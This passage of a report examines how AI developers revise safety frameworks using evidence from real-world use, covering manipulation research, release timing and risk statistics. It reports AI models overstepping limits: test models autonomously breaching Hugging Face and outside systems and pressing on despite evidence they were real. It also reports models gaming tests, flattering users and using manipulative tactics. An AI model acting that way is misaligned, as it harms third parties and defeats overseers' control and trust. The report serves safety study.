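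Guru and colleagues list both measures among the ways they are using their findings, though Anthropic might have introduced some version of them anyway. The restrictions on Mythos, by contrast, came mainly from tests before release.

The evidence also contributed to a change in data retention. Some attackers split their work into requests that look harmless one at a time, and others use a stolen account to attack the customer who owns it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that it had seen such attacks in real use and had caught several only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none.

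Those customers may include companies with strict confidentiality duties, and ai.rud.is predicts that some heavily regulated ones will leave. A bank that chose Claude because Anthropic stored none of its prompts would notice this change much sooner than a new row in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

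## Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation, and the record of other developers

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Google credits its own research for the addition, not evidence from real-world use, although people already use chatbots to try to influence one another. The experiments Google later published used recruited participants.

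### Google's categories from 2024 to 2026

Google's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026. The table shows the main changes between these versions.

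| Version | Change | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment added | None in the change log |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added; AI research thresholds extended to cover misaligned models | Its own research on manipulation; possible future models that resist human control |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked levels added; misalignment merged with AI research | To spot less extreme risks sooner; none for the merger |

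Google's change log lists only dates for the first three versions. It gives no reason, for example, why autonomy was no longer a separate category by version 3.0, or why biosecurity had grown to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* lists it and misuse as the two kinds of risk in the second version. In version 3.0, Google set two levels for deceptive alignment. A model reached the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reached the second if Google still couldn't rule this out while a monitor read the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google called both levels illustrative and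 gave no rules for when the risk was acceptable.

In version 3.1, Google kept the first level almost word for word as a tracked level within the merged category. This level now has more force, because a model that reaches it needs periodic assessments of the remaining risk. Google dropped the second level, which described the more dangerous model, and did not mention this in the change log. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, calls the first level's definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had met it.

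The public evidence about misalignment at that stage came mostly from tests rather than public use. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) mentioned as background that some recent models had plotted and deceived people in test scenarios. In one test in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system checks only occasionally, so a model scores best by working out when it can cheat unnoticed. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four challenges of this kind.

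Google also changed how it judges chemical and biological risk in September 2025, which may have mattered more than some of the changes to the list. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the "alert threshold", an early warning set slightly below a critical level. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach that threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. Google DeepMind said the updated framework was better calibrated to "real world harm".

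Google used that phrase for estimates of the harm a model might cause, not for evidence from real-world use. It based the estimates on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment, and called them highly uncertain because there was so little historical data. Google did change how it applied a threshold, but a link between that change and people's use of Gemini is conceivable, not established. The tracked level for these weapons, added seven months later, may catch some models that the recalibrated threshold lets through.

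Version 3.1 gave evidence from real-world use a slightly larger role, but only for risks the framework already tracked. Unlike version 3.0, it mentions incidents as part of the monitoring that could change a safety case.

### What Google means by harmful manipulation

Google's researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone by getting around or weakening their ability to reason. A chatbot that accurately describes a drug's side effects may persuade a patient not to take it. If the chatbot invents a shortage so that the patient orders the drug today, it is manipulating them.

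The process of manipulation is harmful because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the attempt fails. The outcome may also be harmful, for instance if a patient takes a drug that makes them ill. Google's framework deals only with outcomes, since its purpose is to prevent severe harm.

A model reaches the critical level if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified. The result must reasonably be additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A chatbot that talks one person out of their savings would fall far short of this level. A model that could reliably do the same to most people it spoke to might reach it, if someone could give it access to enough people.

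Google calls its harmful manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends less strict security for models that reach this threshold than for those that automate AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI removed persuasion under criteria that exclude slow, remediable harms. Google described the risk in much the same way, but kept the category and used that description to justify less strict precautions.

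### Where the category came from

When they announced the category, Flynn and colleagues said it built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The Gemini 3 Pro report traces the threat model to a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which classified possible harms and the mechanisms behind them. Google's internal experts then chose the areas of life where severe harm seemed most plausible.

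This explains the content of the category better than its timing. El-Sayed and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, a month before Google's first framework, but Google didn't add the category for another 17 months. In July 2025, shortly before the addition, the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names harmful manipulation as a risk. Google's rules for updating version 3.0 also use the term "systemic risk", the EU's term for the gravest risks from these models. Google hasn't said that the code prompted the addition, but the timing and wording suggest that it contributed.

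Google did have evidence from real-world use on this subject. In January 2025, its threat intelligence staff reported on how state-backed hackers and propagandists were using Gemini. The propagandists used it to research topics, invent personas, write and translate messages, and look for ways to reach more people. The analysts found that Gemini made these groups more productive but had not given them new capabilities.

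Google released version 2.0 of its framework less than a week later, without a category for manipulation. When it added one in September, it cited no observed misuse of Gemini in the announcement or the updated framework, and it cited none in version 3.1. The omission from the announcement matters most, because Google explained its reasons there.

The category's scope also suggests that the misuse reports did not shape it. The propagandists used Gemini as a writing tool, and their readers never talked to it. Google's threshold covers a model that changes people's minds while interacting with them, and Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of AI to produce material for influence campaigns. We would expect a category shaped by the misuse reports to cover this use.

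Google's work on cyberattacks shows that it uses evidence from outside the laboratory when it has some. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers, and estimated how much AI could reduce that cost. It also used threat intelligence to choose which skills to test. This evidence concerned cyberattacks in general rather than misuse of Gemini, and it informed tests for a risk category that Google already had.

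Under the two-part test, Google changed the list of risks it tracks when it added harmful manipulation. Google linked the addition to research. Evidence from real-world use could conceivably have played a role, but Google did not say that it did.

### The experiments on manipulation

Google first reported human tests for its new harmful manipulation category in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. It recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies of the same model with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, with one study on each subject in each country.

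Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of roughly equal size. One group read cards with arguments for one side. The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but had instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The third talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Each conversation had at least five exchanges.

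Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, sometimes by giving up part of their payment. The researchers had invented all the charities, funds and supplements, and explained this at the end.

| Subject | Decision | Ways to act on it | Result compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a national policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a bonus | Both versions of the model shifted more opinions and won more promises to sign |
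| Finance | Divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund | Ask for an adviser; stake a small bonus | Both versions shifted more opinions and got more people to stake money |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Ask for an adviser; give up part of a bonus for a trial | The model told to manipulate reversed more opinions; the other version strengthened fewer |

The poor result on health may have several causes. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health. The researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, which people may trust more than summaries of search results or analysts' opinions.

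Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its model only on British volunteers, as Google did for the November report, could therefore misjudge the model's effects elsewhere.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often the model tried to manipulate people and how successfully it influenced them. For the first measure, they used another language model to check the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate.

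The model told to manipulate used these tactics more than three times as often as the other version. But on public policy, the researchers found no significant difference in how many people the two versions influenced.

Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that included them. People were more likely to move towards it in conversations where the model disparaged other groups or encouraged distrust of the world around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model might also have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

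This result matters for testing before a release because a developer can count manipulative tactics automatically, whereas measuring their effect requires thousands of volunteers. If the two had risen and fallen together, a developer could have used the count to predict the effect. Google had already found in November that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor but was not significantly better at changing people's minds. Its results were well short of the alert threshold.

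Google relies mainly on the measure of effectiveness to decide whether a model has reached the critical level. That measure fits the threshold, but it includes the effects of honest persuasion. If a participant moves money into the riskier fund after the model has explained long-term returns and hinted that the offer is about to close, the study records the change but can't show which argument caused it. Part of the model's advantage may simply be that people can ask a chatbot questions, which they can't do with a card.

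These experiments are laboratory evidence, even though participants thought some of their own money was at stake. The researchers could not ethically expose anyone to serious harm, so they used choices about sleep supplements as a proxy for more serious decisions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the method as a way to measure manipulation in the real world, but also warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

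The experiments can't be the reason Google added the category, because they came afterwards. But they have made the category more useful by giving Google a repeatable test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company assessed manipulation again for a model it released that October.

Google could use part of this method to gather evidence from real-world use. The automated search for manipulative tactics needs only transcripts, so Google could run it on ordinary conversations to estimate how often Gemini uses these tactics. Measuring their effect on users would be much harder, because Google would need to know what users believed before they opened the app and what they would have done without it.

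### Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

METR counts at least twelve AI developers that have published safety frameworks. Meta and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Amazon also included nuclear and radiological weapons and automated AI research. Other companies already tracked all of these risks, so the categories are not evidence that either company had learned of a new risk from its users.

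Microsoft's first framework, also from February 2025, covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both additions match risks named in the EU's code, so regulation is a more likely explanation for the change than anything Microsoft learned from people using its products.

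xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is a better test because a serious and very public case of misuse came between two versions of its framework. In August 2025, xAI (2025) divided risks into malicious use and loss of control, and promised to adjust its framework as models and "use cases" evolved. That wording leaves room for usage evidence, though it doesn't commit xAI to a review after an incident. The company kept the same two categories in a new version dated 31 December 2025, which it said complied with California's law on frontier AI.

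Around that time, users were getting Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, including some of children. The abuse drew worldwide attention in January 2026, and xAI restricted the image tools. Under this report's definitions, this restriction was a change in safeguards.

xAI also changed its list, six months after the abuse began. In the version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) names harmful manipulation as a risk domain, along with offensive cybersecurity and loss of control. Despite the timing, the content does not suggest a response to the scandal, because harmful manipulation is about changing what people believe or do, and the victims of the image abuse were mostly people who had never spoken to Grok. In a footnote, xAI also says that it was following the EU's code.

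One phrase in the June framework could cover the image abuse. xAI says that severe or systemic harms may affect fundamental rights, and making sexual images of someone without their consent plainly violates those rights. But this wording closely follows the definition of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act, so it isn't good evidence that xAI had Grok's images in mind.

xAI had also begun testing for manipulation before it issued the new framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, includes an assessment of harmful manipulation and cites the 2025 framework as the basis for its tests. The June revision therefore gave a formal place to something xAI was already measuring. A link between the image abuse and the new category is conceivable, but the EU's code explains the change much better.

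## Why usage evidence comes too late for the model that produced it

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before people can use it, so evidence from their use comes too late for that model's gate. If xAI had added a risk category because of the sexualised images that Grok produced, the category would still have come too late for the version of Grok that produced them. The evidence can inform the gate for a later model, but only if the developer finds the problem and acts on it before that model comes out.

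### The timing condition

Let *d* be the time from a model's release to a reliable finding about its use, *r* the time the developer then needs to revise its framework and build a test, and *g* the gap between that release and the next. The evidence can gate the next model only if

*d* + *r* < *g*

OpenAI's experience with mental health shows that a company can find a problem quickly and still respond too late for its next release. OpenAI began rolling out its flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and had concluded by 27 April that something was wrong, so *d* was three days. It announced standard tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies on 27 October, so *r* was 183 days and the total was 186. GPT-5, the next main model in ChatGPT, had come out on 7 August, 105 days after the update and 81 days before the tests were announced.

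These dates are approximate. OpenAI may have used drafts of the tests before announcing them, and a narrower check for flattery may have been ready in time for GPT-5. The October tests also drew on more than the April finding. Counting from the March study of emotional use instead raises *r* to 220 days, but on either count the tests came too late for GPT-5.

The flattery was easy to notice because it showed up in ordinary conversations, but other findings take much longer. Anthropic needed a year of data on banned accounts, from March 2025 to March 2026, to show that cyber misuse was becoming more serious. In roughly the same period, it released eight models, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the list in its February 2026 Risk Report.

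Revising a framework can also take much longer than building a test. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework 16 months after the first, and version 2 still appears to be in force almost 20 months later. Google's recent versions have come about seven months apart. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, so it can revise its policy quickly. For a company like that, the slow part is more likely to be working out a threat model and finding a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones.

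### The release pace of late 2026

Google's autumn releases left very little time to gather and act on usage evidence from one model before the next came out. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) dates Gemini 4 Argon to 30 September, Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. The gaps between releases are 41, two and six days, an average of about 16 days.

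Google had been releasing its smaller models quickly before that. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) implies an average gap of about 35 days. The table shows how many releases would precede a new test if finding the problem and building the test took 186 days, as in the mental health case.

| Release pace | Average gap | Releases before the test is ready |
|---|---|---|
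| ChatGPT's main model, April to August 2025 | 105 days | 1 |
| Google's Flash models, 2026 | About 35 days | 5 |
| Google's Gemini 4 models, autumn 2026 | About 16 days | 11 |

The last row probably overstates the problem, because some of these models are closely related. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores only one point higher than Carbon on the firm's index of general ability. If Google lacked a test it needed for Carbon, releasing Neon without that test might add little risk.

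For dangerous capabilities, a better measure of *g* is the time until the next model that can do considerably more. That gap can be long even when releases are frequent. In early September, Fortune noted that Google still hadn't released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which the company had expected to release in June. But this measure doesn't suit every harm. The GPT-4o update made the model worse for some vulnerable people without any obvious jump in ability.

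When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less additional training, so it could release them more often. It planned to rely on automated tests that could keep up, and to use occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were still valid. Automation makes existing tests much quicker to run, but does less to shorten the months a company may spend noticing a new problem and deciding what to measure.

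The gap is also partly the developer's choice. A company with a worrying finding can hold its next model until the test is ready. But it loses customers if its rivals keep releasing models, and it has to decide before it has the test results that would justify the delay.

### Why use finds what tests miss

Late evidence is still worth having, because real use is so much larger than any test. Suppose a model causes some harm in a fraction *p* of conversations, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance of at least one case in *n* conversations is

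1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the harm occurs once in a million conversations, a developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a case. In 100 million real conversations, we would expect about 100 cases. The developer would need about three million test conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. That is a very large test, but a popular chatbot might have that many conversations in a morning.

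Someone also has to notice the case. If users and automated filters pick up one case in 50, the developer should expect to learn of two of the 100, and has about an 86 percent chance of learning of at least one. If they pick up one in 1,000, the developer will probably learn of none. *d* varies so much partly because some harms are easier to notice than others. A chatbot that praises every bad idea gets mocked on social media, while a person who gradually stops seeing their friends may never report anything.

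More conversations also don't make a slow harm appear sooner. If emotional dependence takes three months to develop, 100 million conversations on launch day contain no cases of it.

Testers don't have to sample conversations at random, because they can write prompts designed to cause a failure they suspect. Suppose such prompts raise the failure rate from one in a million to one in 1,000. Then 10,000 tests should produce about ten failures, and the developer can find the problem before anyone outside the company encounters it. For harms that somebody has already thought of, a good test can therefore reveal more than a great deal of ordinary use. Ordinary use is better at revealing harms that nobody has thought of, or that depend on circumstances testers wouldn't think to reproduce, such as a user's fourth sleepless night in a row.

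### What a clean record leaves open

The same arithmetic shows how little we can conclude from an absence of cases. If the harm occurs at a rate of *p* per conversation, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher.

After 100 million conversations without a case, the rate is therefore probably below three in 100 million. That would be an excellent result for rude or useless answers, but it is much less reassuring for catastrophes. If a model has ten billion conversations in a year without a catastrophe, the upper limit is three in ten billion, which allows for up to three catastrophes in another year of the same use. This yearly limit is the same however many conversations the model has, because more conversations lower the limit per conversation but also create more chances for a catastrophe.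 Lowering the limit to one catastrophe a century this way would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

Nobody takes this calculation as a reason to expect three catastrophes a year, because we know other things about what a catastrophe requires. For example, someone who wants to spread a disease has to make the pathogen, and most people who ask a chatbot about viruses have no laboratory. But we get that reassurance from the threat model, not the usage record. OpenAI made a related point when it wrote that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

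Developers can get more from usage evidence by counting how often the steps that would precede a catastrophe occur. If a disaster would require someone to get past a model's safeguards, obtain a working plan and then carry it out, the first step will happen far more often than the last. A company that sees 40 successful attempts to get past its safeguards has learned something important about the risk, even though no catastrophe has occurred.

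The formula also depends on the next billion conversations resembling the last billion. They may not, because attackers learn from one another and customers connect models to new tools. If many companies give a model access to their payment systems, its earlier record without serious incidents becomes weaker evidence about what will happen next.

### Whether the evidence can affect the current model

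Usage evidence comes too late to gate the current model if that model goes from the laboratory to the whole public in one step and the developer can't change anything afterwards. In most releases, the developer either expands access in stages or can make changes later, so usage evidence can still gate the current model.

Anthropic had some evidence from outside use before it released Opus 4.6 to the public. It ran a pilot with external users and, for the first time, analysed a model's safety in conversations that pilot users had agreed to share. It found moderate differences from Opus 4.5, which varied with the method of analysis, and no significant unexpected concerns. The pilot was small compared with a full release, but it shows that developers can gather some usage evidence before release.

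Early evidence helps only if the developer measures the right thing, though. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update in a small trial before the full release, and the results looked good.

A staged release extends the idea of a pilot. Evidence from the limited release can determine whether the general release goes ahead if the time to notice a problem (*d*) plus the time to build a test for it (*r*) is less than the time between the two releases (*s*), or *d* + *r* < *s*. Google announced that Argon was available to everyone on 13 October, 13 days after its debut (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A problem that took three days to notice would have left ten days to build a test. That may be enough for a check on flattery, but probably not for a study of emotional dependence.

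Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. In April 2026 it gave the model to a small group of outside customers and did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) treats this restriction as reducing the risks from outside use so far that the assessment leaves them out. The customers belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic promised the programme and additional participants up to $100 million in usage credits, at a price of $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

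A restricted release on this scale can still involve a lot of use. If participants spent half the credits on output, they would get 400 billion tokens, enough for four million sessions of 100,000 tokens each. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions would then have a 98 percent chance of happening at least once.

The bigger limitation is that the people a company can most safely trust with an early model are often the least likely to reveal how others will misuse it. Security teams looking for flaws in their own software can show a developer how well the model works and how often it oversteps its instructions. But they provide little evidence about what an extortion gang would do with it, and almost none about how it affects someone who is lonely.

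Mythos Preview also never reached the second stage. In June, Anthropic moved to a newer model, giving trusted partners Mythos 5 and the public the more heavily filtered Fable 5. The restricted release therefore gave the company about two months to learn something useful for the successor. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains the Fable models by citing the danger of what such models can do, not anything its partners did with the preview.

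Developers can also act after a general release if they host the model on their own computers. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o about five days after it began rolling out the flattering version. Withdrawal limits how many people are exposed to a harm, which is valuable when the harm is frequent and each case is fairly small. If a model harms 40 people a day, withdrawing it after five days instead of 50 spares 1,800 people. But 200 people have already been harmed by then, and if the first case is a catastrophe, withdrawal comes too late. A company also needs a safe older version to go back to, and business customers may have built products that depend on the new one.

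Tightening access is less disruptive. Anthropic has updated its misuse filters after investigating attacks, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools. In both cases, evidence from use led the company to change what people could do with a model already available.

A revised framework can also apply to an older model. Anthropic applies version 3 of its policy to all the models its February 2026 report covers, regardless of when it released them or which version was in force then. If the company added a category because of misuse of Opus 4.6, it could assess Opus 4.6 under that category in the next Risk Report. Anthropic would already have released the model, but it would still have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

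A developer that has published a model's weights can post a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one. The developer also learns more slowly how the model is being used, because it can't monitor those copies. The argument that usage evidence comes too late is therefore strongest for these models. A developer could weaken it by hosting the model for several months before publishing the weights, so that at least some usage evidence arrives first.

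### When experience with one model is evidence about the next

Developers can also use an earlier model's clean record as evidence that a similar new model is safe. Anthropic relied on this argument when it assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. People had used its earlier models very widely, including for high-stakes work. Anthropic reasoned that if any of those models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, someone would probably have seen warning signs, and nobody had. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have such goals either, because its training and abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.5.

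This use of evidence largely avoids the delay from *r*, since the company doesn't need a new category or test. It only needs enough experience with the old model before it releases the new one, so the condition becomes roughly *d* < *g*.

Even that requirement may be hard to meet, because Opus 4.5 had been public for only about ten weeks when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle hide its goals for many months after release. It considers this very unlikely for models at that level, because it would expect to see less successful attempts first and can draw on evidence from a series of earlier models as well as the latest one.

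A clean record is fairly strong evidence that a model isn't pursuing a harmful goal across all kinds of work, because that behavior would have had many chances to show up. But a model that misbehaves only in one rare situation could have the same record, for the reasons behind the 3/*n* limit. Anthropic says its case against this kind of failure is weaker.

Experience outside tests also helps address the possibility that a sufficiently clever model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, a problem that more testing can't easily solve. The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* presents this as the argument's main appeal, and calls experience with existing models one of the best available answers to the worry that a model is faking its test results. METR also relied partly on experience with earlier models when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025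 assessment and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

Anthropic sets three conditions for using the argument. The company must have experience deploying a model with similar training, that model must not be dramatically less capable than the new one, and it must have shown no significant warning signs despite serious efforts to find them. Anthropic warns that nobody can use the argument to show in advance that all of the company's future models will be safe. The argument also fails if someone has secretly tampered with the new model's training data, because two models can then have nearly the same abilities but behave very differently.

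Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which was mainly about Opus 4, had made a similar distinction. It left out most of the evidence from after Opus 4's release because Anthropic wanted an analysis it could apply to later models with similar abilities and risks, and those models would have no such evidence of their own at release. Anthropic concluded that the analysis covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

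The argument was much harder to make for Mythos Preview, whose gain in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between previous releases. Anthropic gave the argument "less overall weight" as a result, but still thought it provided some evidence because the models were similar enough in the parts of development that matter most for their goals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak and noted that Anthropic more or less admitted this.

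The criticism is fair, because a jump in ability weakens one step in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic trusted the clean record of its earlier models partly because they weren't good enough at deception to hide harmful goals across so much use. That is still a good reason to trust the record of Opus 4.6. But a more capable successor with such goals might be able to hide them, so Anthropic couldn't assume that use would reveal them. Giving the earlier record "less weight" is sensible, though Anthropic doesn't say how large a jump would reduce that weight to nothing.

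In the same document, Anthropic warns that a model's alignment depends heavily on the details of its final training, so findings about one model don't automatically extend to later models, even similar ones. Anthropic expects to redo the analysis for any new training run that could change the conclusions.

The argument is also much less useful for assessing misuse, because it concerns only whether a model will behave as its predecessor did. A successor could behave identically while giving criminals far more capable help. Even for misalignment, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but rated it riskier than any earlier one because it was so much more capable.

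A problem found in one model can also change how a company assesses the next, without the company first adding a risk category. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk because of test incidents, and it kept the higher rating when it released Fable 5.1. A developer can learn more from a single clear failure than from millions of uneventful conversations, since the failure proves that such a failure is possible.

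In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes its next internal model, which it calls Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The smaller gap makes it easier to apply experience with Mythos 5 to Model 2, but limits on access to Mythos 5 mean that less of this experience comes from outside the company. Axios reports that Anthropic uses both models heavily inside the company and has no current plans to release Model 2, so nearly everything it learns from Model 2's use will come from its own staff and systems.

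## Evidence from internal use and testing, which can arrive before release

A developer's staff and testers use a model before the public does, so what they learn can still affect its release. This is a borderline case of evidence from real-world use, because the events are real but don't involve public use.

In 2026, evidence from internal use and testing changed ratings, safeguards and release plans at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company appears to have added, dropped or redefined a risk category because of it.

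| Event in 2026 | Source of the evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use | Staff access, tests, monitoring |
| OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face | Testing | Training schedule, safeguards, a new test; OpenAI also promised to revise its framework |
| OpenAI's Astra rated Critical for cybersecurity | Testing | Rating, release timing, access, safeguards |
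| Claude models' access to outside systems | Testing | Tests and monitoring; contributed to a higher misalignment rating |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and forecasts | Anthropic declared its threshold met |

### A pause during internal use

The clearest case of internal use providing evidence in time involved a model that OpenAI had trained for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

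A test can miss such failures because it is too short. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step. A ten-step test has about a 1 percent chance of catching a failure, while a 500-step task has about a 39 percent chance of producing one. Checking each action separately can also miss failures, because every step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces a result the user didn't want.

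OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on the new tests, the model also behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging because a company can easily train a model to pass a test without fixing the underlying problem.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing in detail what had happened. But he complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes practical problems for a planned deployment. He doubted that monitoring and fewer incidents would be enough if a model was still inclined to get around its restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI also tried to reduce that inclination through training, though tests built from known failures can't show that it is gone.

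OpenAI's framework already had a research category for long-range autonomy, which covers models that can carry out a long attack without human direction. Findings like these could support moving that category to the tracked list, but OpenAI used them to improve its tests and safeguards.

### Models under test that reached outside systems

Fortune (2026) reported that, in July 2026, models planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face by themselves while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, and was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do.

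OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case. It isolated risky work more strictly and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

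OpenAI also based a test on the breach. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, did try this in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were removed, while Astra never did. A week after publishing these results, OpenAI explained in more detail how the test related to Astra's training and warned that the absence of failures didn't show that the model was reliable in other settings.

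Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, we can learn little from it about what ordinary users could have done with the same model, but a good deal about the danger of testing powerful models with those safeguards switched off.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests of hacking ability, and it later found a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards it applies to released models.

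The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, the month before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic didn't find the case until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant ones. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as these four.

Anthropic also reinterpreted the first three cases. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

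Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

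### Anthropic's higher misalignment rating

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, explicitly linking the rating to real events. But its policy doesn't set a rating at which the company must hold back a model.

Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but the higher rating may not be the reason. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

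METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk was probably "low", as stated, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic considers the incidents more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. That is a reasonable explanation for why it didn't change its categories. It had already seen milder forms of both behaviours, such as a model that justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. It also found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated or tried to evade oversight.

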